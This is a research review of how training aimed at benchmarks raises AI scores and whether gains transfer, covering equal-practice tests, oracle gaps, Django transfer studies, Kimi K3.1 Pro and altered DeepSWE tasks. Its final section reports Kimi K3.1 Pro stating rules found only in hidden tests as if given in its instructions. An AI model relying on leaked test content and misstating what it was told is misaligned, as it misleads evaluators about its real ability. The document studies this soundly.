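The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had post-trained for mathematical reasoning. In the published scores, the post-trained versions led the original by 27 points on average. After equal practice, this lead almost disappeared. The change was more extreme for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 0.6% on MATH500 at first and 40.5% after the extra practice. A post-trained version of it went from 50.0% to 46.3%, so the gap shrank from 49 points to six. A model can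 hardly learn that much mathematics from one solved problem and its own majority votes, so the original model could probably already solve many of the problems but failed to give its answers in a usable form.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger reasoning model, kept its lead after equal practice on the task type. The tests may have understated that lead, because the researchers limited answers to 3,072 tokens and models like this one tend to reason at greater length. Familiarity with the task type therefore does not explain all reasoning gains from post-training.

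To test whether practising on the benchmark's own questions gave models an unfair advantage, the researchers had models practise on half of MATH500 and scored them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. The practice method doesn't suit programming, because it depends on recognising when several attempts have reached the same answer, and Wang and Heckel note that agreement is not a reliable sign of correct code. It therefore can't be used to equalise models on SWE-bench Verified.

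### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, investigated a related problem: whether a benchmark can distinguish a model that has practised similar questions from one that has practised the test itself. Many benchmarks come in two parts, a training split for practice and a test split for scoring. The researchers trained one copy of a model on the training split and another, which they call the oracle, on the test split. They scored both on the test split and calculated the Oracle Performance Gap:

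gap = (oracle's score − other copy's score) / oracle's score

The gap measures how much the oracle gained from access to the test questions, so a gap near zero means that ordinary practice was just as good. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of maths problems (MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler, which was compiled from public sources) and a set of healthcare questions (HeadQA).

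| Benchmark | Starting score | After reinforcement learning on the training split | After reinforcement learning on the test split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

For a three-billion-parameter model, the gaps ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%. The researchers also found small gaps with a Llama model, with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and on three more sets of reasoning questions. They conclude that keeping test questions out of training no longer ensures that a benchmark measures generalisation well.

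The small gap could also be a sign that reinforcement learning worked well, rather than a fault in the benchmark. A model that does as well on new questions as on those it has practised has normally generalised well. On this reading, the copy trained on MATH's training split learned everything that practice on the test split could have taught it, without seeing any test questions.

The oracle's scores support this second reading. After up to five passes of training on the MATH test questions, it still got 26% of them wrong, so it had clearly not memorised the answers. This kind of reinforcement learning never shows the model a solution, which makes memorising difficult. The oracle is therefore a weak stand-in for a model trained on leaked solutions.

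Chen and colleagues contrast these results with those from fine-tuning on written answers, where the gaps ranged from 5% to 36%. But fine-tuning seems to have damaged the models, which makes these gaps poor evidence of how much memorising normally helps. In five of the eight comparisons, the model trained on the test answers scored lower than the starting model. On MATH, for example, the seven-billion-parameter model fell from 68.8% to 64.2%.

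Much of the benefit of practice also came from a small share of the data. On HeadQA, the seven-billion-parameter model rose from 52.2% to 72.9% after training on a tenth of the training split, and the other nine-tenths added only 2.3 points. Before this training, the seven-billion-parameter model had scored lower than the three-billion-parameter version. This suggests that the larger model had the knowledge but struggled with the format, as in Wang and Heckel's experiments.

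A small gap can't show how far the improvement extends beyond the benchmark, so the researchers ran several stress tests. In one, they trained two models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems that were progressively less like the training problems. The seven-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The smaller model gained 2.3 points and lost 3.8. These losses amount to two or three answers out of 80, so they could easily be chance. The decline across the groups appeared in both models and is better evidence that practice helps less as problems become less like those in training.

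In another test, the researchers trained five copies of a model, each on MATH problems of one difficulty level. Averaged across the levels, all five scored between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the copy trained on them beat the others by an average of 9.1 points, compared with 2.6 on the easiest. This comparison used the training problems themselves, so familiarity with the exact questions may account for part of the difference.

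In the last test, a language model rewrote problems so that a familiar rule, such as the usual order of arithmetic operations, no longer applied. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the smaller model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. Human reviewers judged about 95% of a sample of the new problems to be solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop. But the main comparison includes only models that had been through reinforcement learning. Without scores from before that training, it isn't clear whether practice made the models more rigid or they would have ignored the new rules anyway.

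Together, the test results are consistent with a model that generalises well to questions like those it practised on and less well to others. For benchmark targeting, the near-zero gaps matter more than the dispute over what to call them, because they show that, at least on these benchmarks, a developer who trains only on permitted material can raise a score as much as one who uses the same method on the test questions.

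### What these methods require

All these experiments used open-weight models because the researchers had to retrain each model before comparing it. Outsiders can retrain a closed model only if the company offers fine-tuning as a service. Zhang and colleagues note that some providers don't easily allow fine-tuning, and argue that the fault then lies with the provider. A fine-tuning service would be enough to compare rankings if it let researchers train every model for long enough and choose suitable settings.

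Estimating θ also requires each model's compute, which is calculated from its number of parameters and training tokens. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included only models whose token counts were public. Leading companies rarely publish either figure for their closed models. If one of these models kept its lead after equal practice, an outsider still couldn't tell how much of that lead came from a larger training run.

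The method also requires a lot of computing power. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours of processing on Nvidia H100 chips, even though the largest had only 70 billion parameters and the tasks were short questions. Giving models equal practice for SWE-bench Verified would mean running every model through thousands of bug-fixing tasks, each with its own workspace and tests. The companies that own the models already have the weights, compute figures and training environments, so they could run such a comparison and publish the scores from before and after the practice.

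Proposals for greater openness have focused on leakage. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call on developers to report how much of each benchmark appears in their training data. These figures are not public for most models, and they would not cover practice on newly written tasks of the same kind as the benchmark's.

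## Whether training for one benchmark improves other work

Training that raises a benchmark score is more valuable if it also improves other work, an effect called transfer. Researchers have tested for transfer directly by training models for one benchmark and then trying them on different tasks, with conflicting results. Models trained to fix SWE-bench-style bugs got no better at other work on the same code, while a model trained on command-line tasks also improved at bug fixing and competition mathematics.

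### Seven bug-fixing models on other Django tasks

In August 2026, Shibaev and colleagues, most of whom work at the programming-tools company JetBrains, published a test of transfer within a single project. They chose Django because it supplies almost half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. If training for the benchmark teaches a model to work in large codebases, the model should also do better at other tasks in Django's code. They used version 4.0.4, from April 2022, because version 4 accounts for more of the benchmark's Django problems than any other major version.

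Each of their tasks concerns one method, which is a function that belongs to a class of objects. There are three types:

- In method generation, the model receives a file with the body of one method removed, along with the method's first line and a description of its purpose. It must write the body.
- In method completion, the model receives the file up to about halfway through a method and must write the rest.
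- In program repair, the model receives a file with one broken method and the output of the tests that failed. It must find the broken method and rewrite it.

More than three-quarters of the test methods had no documentation, so the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write a description of each method in a standard form. Most of the broken methods were failed attempts by three Qwen3 models of different sizes. To choose the grading tests, they replaced each method with a line that returns nothing and noted which of Django's own tests then failed. A correct answer had to pass all of those tests.

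They used 3,180 methods for training and 359 for testing, keeping related classes on the same side of the split so that inherited code would not reveal answers. To test on tasks less similar to the training data, they added 341 recent, self-contained programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench.

They then tested seven public models that other teams had trained for SWE-bench-style bug fixing. Each model got one prompt and one attempt per task, without a harness. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with the model it was trained from. The SWE-bench figures come from the teams' own reports.

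| Trained model | Starting model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
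| R2EGym-7B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in the other 10. Only DeepSWE-Preview improved on more tests than it got worse on.

Two models, OpenHands LM and SWE-agent-LM-7B, account for almost nine-tenths of the total loss on the Django tasks. Both sometimes failed to follow the instructions. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for instance, often wrapped its answer in tags, which made the code impossible to run. On average, the other five models gained 25.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, lost 1.6 on the Django tasks and stayed about level on LiveCodeBench. For them, the training seems to have been irrelevant to the other tasks rather than harmful.

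Six of the seven models got slightly better at method generation. The individual gains are too small to be reliable, since a score of about 65% on 359 tasks has a standard error of 2.5 points, but their consistency suggests a modest benefit. Six of the seven got worse at repair, even though it is the task most like SWE-bench.

### Training on one Django task at a time

The researchers also fine-tuned two models themselves, using the 3,180 training methods for one type of task at a time. The table shows the changes in points.

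| Starting model | Trained on | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Generation | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Generation | +5.3 | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Completion | −33.2 | +13.1 | −16.4 | −0.3 |
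| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | +23.1 | −0.3 |

All six models improved at the task they were trained on, but they got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on the other tests. The smaller model trained on completion did badly on those tests because it had overfitted to the completion task's answer format.

There is one sign of transfer in these results. For both model sizes, training on repair improved generation more than half as much as training on generation did. The shared format may explain this, since both tasks require a complete method, while completion requires only the second half. But models trained on generation got worse at repair.

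### What the Django study leaves open

The researchers fine-tuned the models lightly, making three passes through the data and training a small set of added parameters, and they did not search for the best settings. The methods were also short, with a median of four lines. Django's code had been public for years, so the starting models may already have been able to reproduce some of the answers, which would make improvement harder to detect.

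The lack of a harness matters more, because the seven models had learned to work in one. Shibaev and colleagues also tested two of them in the SWE-agent harness, telling them which file to edit without showing its contents and giving them ten steps to write the missing method. SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 39.6% of the tasks, compared with 8.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The seven-billion-parameter versions solved 24.5% and none, respectively. In the harness, training for bug fixing helped a great deal with a different kind of task.

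But SWE-agent-LM-32B needed 75 steps in the harness to reach 63.5%, while its starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had scored 64.1% from a single prompt. The training apparently taught the model to operate a harness without making it much better at writing Django code. That would also explain why the starting model scored only 7% on SWE-bench Verified, although it could already write nearly two-thirds of the missing methods. Operating a harness is useful to anyone who works with a coding agent, but a reader who sees a score rise from 7% to 40% will probably assume that the model has become a much better programmer.

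The results may not apply to the largest models. To check that their tasks were solvable, the researchers ran eight closed models on them. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 8 points at generation, 13 at completion and 18 at repair, so it improved even on tasks that OpenAI is unlikely to have targeted. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at generation and completion but was 7 points worse at repair. A new generation of models can differ in pretraining and size as well as post-training, so these comparisons can't show what post-training contributed. Shibaev and colleagues accept that large developers have better evidence of general improvement, because those developers report gains on many benchmarks, including some outside coding.

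### Command-line practice that helped with bugs and mathematics

Ivison and colleagues found much more transfer when they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on their command-line tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. This nine-point gain matched the one on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the kind of test the tasks were meant for. The model's score on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions rose from 72.2% to 93.3%.

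The AIME gain probably doesn't come entirely from better mathematical ability. The model had access to a command line, and after training it used it on geometry problems, which the original model did not do. The researchers reported a score without the command line only for the original model (67.5%), so better tool use may explain much of the 21-point rise.

They also tested transfer in the opposite direction by training the same model on SWE-smith's synthetic bug-fixing tasks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 6.8 points, compared with 9.1 after training on command-line tasks. On the related Terminal-Bench Lite, the gains were 10.8 and 16.2 points. Training on bug fixing therefore produced at least two-thirds of the gain from training on the kind of task being tested.

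The SWE-agent-LM models in the Django study were also trained on SWE-smith, but by imitating worked examples, and they showed no such transfer. The difference could be due to the training method, or to Ivison and colleagues testing their model in the harness it was trained in. They investigated the second possibility by repeating Terminal-Bench Lite in three other harnesses.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
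|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own, used in training | 49.4% | 65.6% | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 42.7% | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9% | 57.8% | 12.9 |
| Terminus-2 | 37.9% | 46.1% | 8.2 |

The model kept most of its gain in two of the harnesses and about half in Terminus-2, where it has to send individual keystrokes, so it had learned more than how to work in one harness. But the researchers measured the gains on SWE-bench Verified and AIME only in the training harness, so part of those gains may depend on that harness.

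### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways to isolate the effect of the training method. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They trained two others to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, one using solutions with long reasoning and the other using more direct solutions. They tested all the copies on four benchmarks in each of three groups. The table gives the average scores.

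| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitation of long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation of direct answers | 32.3 | 45.2 | 29.0 |

The "other reasoning" group covers science, medicine, planning and programming. The non-reasoning group includes following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Training models to imitate long reasoning improved mathematics scores almost as much as reinforcement learning, but it more than halved the average score on non-reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the LiveCodeBench score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%, although no model's post-training included programming.

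The similar gains in other reasoning are misleading because they come largely from one planning benchmark, ACPBench. The starting model scored 10.7% on it and all three trained models scored between 65% and 70%, which suggests that they had mainly learned to give answers in a form the grader accepted. On the other three benchmarks in the group, reinforcement learning added an average of 9.5 points and imitation of long reasoning added 0.9.

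ACPBench also distorts the measure of transfer that the researchers propose:

gain in a group = average of (new score − old score) / old score

transferability index = 100 × (gain in the other group / gain in mathematics)

A positive index means that performance also improved outside mathematics. The model that imitated direct answers has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, and the model trained by reinforcement learning has 79.6. The ordinary scores are a better guide than the index, which is so high for the first model because its ACPBench score rose more than sixfold while it improved little at mathematics, making the denominator small.

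Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 public reasoning models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred better. This comparison is less controlled than the experiment because the models differ in their data and starting points, but the results agree.

The proposed explanation is that imitation pulls a model towards another model's way of writing, while reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own successful attempts and so disturbs less of what it has already learned. The finding that reinforcement learning changed the model's word predictions less supports this explanation. The researchers' measurements of internal activity support it less well. On non-reasoning tasks, that activity shifted by similar amounts, 36.9 units after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitation of long reasoning, even though the first model gained about seven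 points on those tasks and the second lost about 25.

Imitation doesn't always prevent transfer. The TerminalHorizon model, for example, learned by imitation and still improved at customer service and mathematics.

### How far a learned method stretches

Reinforcement learning also has limits. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) describes an Allen Institute for AI experiment that tested three kinds of generalisation with mathematics problems generated from 40 templates. The researchers trained two seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 problems at a time.

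In the first test, a model practised easy problems and then attempted harder ones of the same type. For example, it practised counting rectangles in an eight-sided figure and then tried a 12-sided one. Scores rose by an average of 38 points on problems like those in training and by 19 on moderately harder ones. Practice on difficulty levels one to four barely helped at level five, even within a single type of problem.

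The second test combined two skills that the models had learned separately. A problem might require finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and then using it to find the roots of a polynomial. The models often mastered each skill but failed when they needed both. In the third test, the familiar method no longer worked and the models had to find another, such as a clever way of counting instead of listing every case. Scores on this test typically stayed near zero.

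These models were small and trained on a narrow range of problems, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models of late 2026. But the results do show that a model can improve greatly on a benchmark while improving little on problems that combine the same mathematics in a new way. Dziri argues that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens solution patterns a model already has, and cites an experiment in which even random rewards raised a Qwen model's accuracy by more than ten points.

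A Stanford system from April 2026 deliberately uses narrow training. In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues first ran a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. A language model compared the successful and failed attempts to identify missing skills, such as searching structured records for a particular flight. The researchers kept a skill if it was missing in at least 10% of failures and was missing at least 20 percentage points more often in failures than in successes. Another language model then built a training environment for each of these skills, with the same tools and policies as the benchmark.

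The researchers trained a separate small add-on for each skill by reinforcement learning, and the original model chose which add-on to use for each task. The score on τ²-bench rose by 14.1 points to 47.0%. With the same number of practice attempts, the system scored 9.2 points higher than a model trained by reinforcement learning in the benchmark's own environment. When the researchers applied the method to ToolSandBox, a test of tool use with 129 tasks, the number of perfect scores rose from 19 to 26.

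Kang and colleagues write that their system "generalizes across different environments". They mean that the method works on both benchmarks, with new practice tasks for each, not that practice for one improved the other. Skill does transfer from invented tasks to benchmark tasks that use the same tools. Because the system builds practice tasks from a model's own failures on a benchmark, it is a good example of how effective targeting can be.

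### Removing the hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a rare comparison of a very large model trained with and without one kind of material. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, as a version of the nearly three-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". As post-training increased, the model became better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security-related text in mid-training, an earlier stage that uses selected data.

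Because anyone would be able to download the finished model, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept general coding tasks. It then ran an in-house test with recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

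| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the security material (released) | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |

Most of the improvement may have transferred from other work. The full rise from K3 was 57 points, of which 48 remained without the security material. To exploit a flaw, a model must understand unfamiliar code, form a theory about how it fails and keep testing that theory. Practice at ordinary programming could improve all of these skills.

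Alternatively, the released model may still have had plenty of security knowledge. It started from K3, and changing the later training data could not erase what K3 had already learned. More post-training may have made the model better at using that knowledge. A filter for security material could also miss debugging tasks that teach much the same skills.

Measuring in percentage points understates the importance of the removed security material, because the unfiltered model was close to the maximum score. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The odds of success (tasks solved divided by tasks failed) rose from 0.5 for K3 to 4.3 without the material and 9.5 with it. On a logarithmic scale of these odds, the material accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, compared with a sixth in percentage points.

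How much K3 had already learned about security would help decide between the two readings. NIST, the US standards agency, reports a joint British and American test in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from the output of Anthropic's Claude, whose safety filters block advanced hacking requests. This account of K3's training is speculation, but if it is correct, K3 had little hacking knowledge for later training to bring out, and the jump to 81% is better evidence of transfer.

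A similar comparison would help to separate the effect of practice from general capability on SWE-bench Verified. A developer could train two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included bug-fixing tasks, and publish both scores.

### What seems to govern transfer

Researchers have tested the effect of the training method most directly. When Huan and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same problems, reinforcement learning transferred to other work much better than imitation did. Their experiment covers only one model of moderate size, and the TerminalHorizon result is an exception to the pattern. The quality of the imitated examples and how far they differ from the model's own style might explain such exceptions, but that is a guess.

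How much training helps also depends on how similar the new task is, at least in the OMEGA experiment, where the benefit shrank as the problems became less like those in training. It is less clear what makes two tasks similar. Once Shibaev and colleagues set aside formatting failures, models trained on SWE-bench-style bugs did no better on Django code than on unrelated puzzles. Yet command-line practice helped with AIME problems, although the two tasks have little in common except the tools the model could use. These results suggest that shared tools and answer formats can matter more than shared subject matter, but none of the experiments varied tools and formats separately from subject matter.

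There is little evidence on the effect of model size. After training on SWE-smith, the seven-billion-parameter SWE-agent-LM lost the ability to answer in an ordinary format, while the 32-billion-parameter version kept it. Larger models may be better at learning a new behavior without losing old ones. Ivison and colleagues trained models from two to 27 billion parameters but compared the sizes only on command-line tests. The largest barely improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 43.6% to 43.9%, perhaps because it came from a newer and stronger series. It is unknown whether any of these findings hold for models with trillions of parameters.

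A broad mix of tasks is the most intuitive explanation for transfer, but it has little direct support. Ivison and colleagues sorted several collections of practice tasks into nine fields, such as security and software engineering, and calculated how evenly each collection covered them:

balance = exp(H) / 9, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of tasks in field i. The balance is 1 if the tasks are spread evenly across fields and about 0.11 if they all belong to one field. The table compares each collection's balance with the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of Qwen3.5-9B after training on that collection. The model scored 20.5% before this training.

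| Practice tasks | Balance | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues' own | 0.997 | 29.6% |
| TermiGen | 0.646 | 21.2% |
| Endless Terminals | 0.481 | 28.4% |
| TerminalTraj | 0.363 | 15.9% |
| CLI-Gym | 0.283 | 24.6% |
| SWE-smith | 0.146 | 27.3% |

The most balanced collection gave the best result, but SWE-smith, the least balanced, came third. The collections also differ in difficulty and quality, which could hide a benefit from breadth, and a single command-line benchmark is a poor test of broad ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's training across hundreds of domains is consistent with breadth helping, but Moonshot also increased the amount of training. A proper test would train two copies of a large model with equal computing power, one only on bug fixing and the other on hundreds of kinds of tasks, and compare them on work that neither had practised.

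## What happens to scores when familiar tasks are changed or replaced

Outsiders can't control what goes into a closed model's training, but they can test the model on altered versions of a benchmark's tasks. If a model solves 80% of the published tasks but only 60% of altered versions that require the same skill, part of its original success probably depended on the published versions. This method requires no access to training data or model weights, so it works on both closed and open models.

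One way to check benchmark scores is to replace the whole benchmark with new problems. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, which was designed to match the school maths in GSM8K, and checked that people found the two sets about equally hard. Some families of models scored lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models did about as well on both. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a much larger difference found in 2023: GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

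Researchers can also edit the existing tasks. An edited task keeps most of the original's wording and files, so a model that has practised the original can be misled into repeating a solution that no longer works. Suppose a model would solve 70% of either version if it had never seen the tasks. Familiarity with the originals might raise its score on them to 80% and lower its score on the edited versions to 62%. The 18-point drop between versions would then overstate how much familiarity had inflated the original score, which was 10 points.

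### Showing that the altered task is no harder

A drop in score is evidence of familiarity only if the altered version is no harder than the original, and small edits can easily add difficulty. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025) describes adding difficulty on purpose by pairing questions and adding answer options. These changes predictably lowered the scores of more capable models on three benchmarks, including GPQA and versions of MMLU. The questions still required the same knowledge, so it could well be wrong to take the lower scores as proof of memorised answers.

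Changing the starting code can have a similar effect. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave coding agents the same tasks and tests but started them from either the code written by the project's programmers or the code the agent itself had left after earlier tasks. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, the agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed earlier tests. Someone editing a benchmark would presumably avoid broken code, but the experiment shows that solve rates can fall by several points without any change to the tasks' requirements.

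The difficulty problem is greatest when a new test entirely replaces the old one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a new version of a coding benchmark whose rules come from open-source maintainers. The table compares six models on the old and new versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
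| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Cognition deliberately made the new version harder. The new reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, so all the scores were likely to fall. But SWE-2 also dropped from third of the six models to last. Its training may have suited the old version's tasks unusually well, or it may simply perform badly on larger tasks, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

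Researchers can control for difficulty by having people attempt both versions, as Hugh Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k. They can also test a model whose training ended before the original tasks appeared, and subtract its drop:

effect of familiarity ≈ drop of the suspected model − drop of a model that never saw the originals

The subtraction works only if added difficulty would lower both models' scores by the same number of points, so the two should be about equally capable. Matching models this way is hard when they improve every few months.

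### DeepSWE and its altered versions

In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo applied the editing method to current coding agents in a benchmark called MaxxBench. They built it from DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks by the company Datacurve, which Epoch AI describes as long engineering tasks in 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. Datacurve had the tasks written from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model could not have learned the solutions from the projects' histories. The agents work without internet access. A hand-written program checks how the finished software behaves, without requiring a particular implementation.

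These precautions protected DeepSWE when it appeared in May 2026, but much less afterwards. In *DeepSWE*, a talk on behalf of Datacurve, Shi (2026) says the benchmark tests work with "no published solution to retrieve". But in *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside check from the same month, Kim (2026) notes that every task comes with a reference solution and the program that grades it. Datacurve's download page for *DeepSWE* gives a single command for running the whole set. Any developer still training a model that summer could have used the tasks as templates or trained on the tasks themselves.

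Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that such changes sharply reduced many agents' scores, and describes a replication with two models. Qin, Liu and colleagues ran both versions of the 89 tasks in the same harness, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

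| Version of the 89 tasks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The drops equal about 12 tasks out of 89 for the DeepSeek model and 14 for Kimi. Kimi's failure rate almost doubled, from 16% to 32%.

### How much of the drop could be chance

With only 89 tasks, chance can move these scores by several points. If all attempts were independent, the standard error of a drop would be

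standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on the original and altered tasks, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts. Here n₁ is 4 × 89 = 356 and n₂ is 2 × 89 = 178. But repeated attempts at one task are not independent, because a model that solves a task once will usually solve it again. In the extreme case where repeats add no information, both n₁ and n₂ would be 89. The table gives the result for both assumptions.

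| Model | Drop (points) | Standard error if all attempts are independent | Standard error if repeats add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 13.3 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 15.8 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

The larger errors are probably overestimates, because they ignore that both versions use the same 89 tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. Even with them, each drop is at least 1.9 standard errors from zero, and both models' scores fell. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drops, but either true drop could plausibly be as small as five points or larger than 20. The 2.5-point gap between the two models is much too small to show that Kimi depends more on familiar tasks than DeepSeek does.

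A more serious doubt is that the edits may have made the tasks harder. A rule about filenames gives an agent one more requirement to meet, and newly written tests can contain new mistakes. The replication did not check for this by testing human programmers or a model known never to have seen the original tasks. If the added difficulty lowered scores by as much as the change of starting code did in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, it would account for more than a third of each drop.

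To help determine why models fail altered tasks, researchers could run the original tests on the code that failed the altered ones. Code from a model that had fallen back on a practised solution would often pass the original tests, whereas code that failed because of the extra difficulty would often fail both. This check would work best on tasks where the edit replaced a requirement. Where the edit only added one, a model that overlooked it would also pass the original tests, even if it had never seen the task.

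### What altered tasks can't detect

Qin, Liu and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of benchmaxxing, or practice on similar tasks. But practice on thousands of similar tasks would raise a model's scores on both the original and altered versions, so most of its benefit would not show up in the drop. An altered DeepSWE task is still a long piece of work in an open-source project, with written instructions and a hidden checker.

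A drop on lightly edited tasks is therefore better evidence that a model depends on the original tasks than that it practiced the task type. This dependence may come from training on those tasks or close copies. A model with no drop could still owe much of its score to practice on the task type. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues detected the advantage from such practice by giving models equal practice, but outsiders usually can't run these experiments on closed models.

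### Rules that appear only in the hidden tests

Researchers have also studied what models write while they work. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that in 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests as if they were part of the instructions. They found that its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this.

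Qin, Liu and colleagues also repeated this study on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In one setting, the models worked on the tasks as usual. In the other, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning to get the model to list the instructions it had received. A second language model then looked for rules that were in the hidden tests but not in the instructions. For the ordinary attempts, it also excluded anything the tested model could have learned from its tools.

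| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When made to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

In one task, the model has to harmonise a tune for four voices in the style of Bach. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four ranges that the hidden tests check. In another task, which involves measuring radioactivity in food, the model considered an extra correction and had a physical reason to apply it, but left it out because it misread its instructions as forbidding it. The answer it submitted was within the range that the hidden test accepts.

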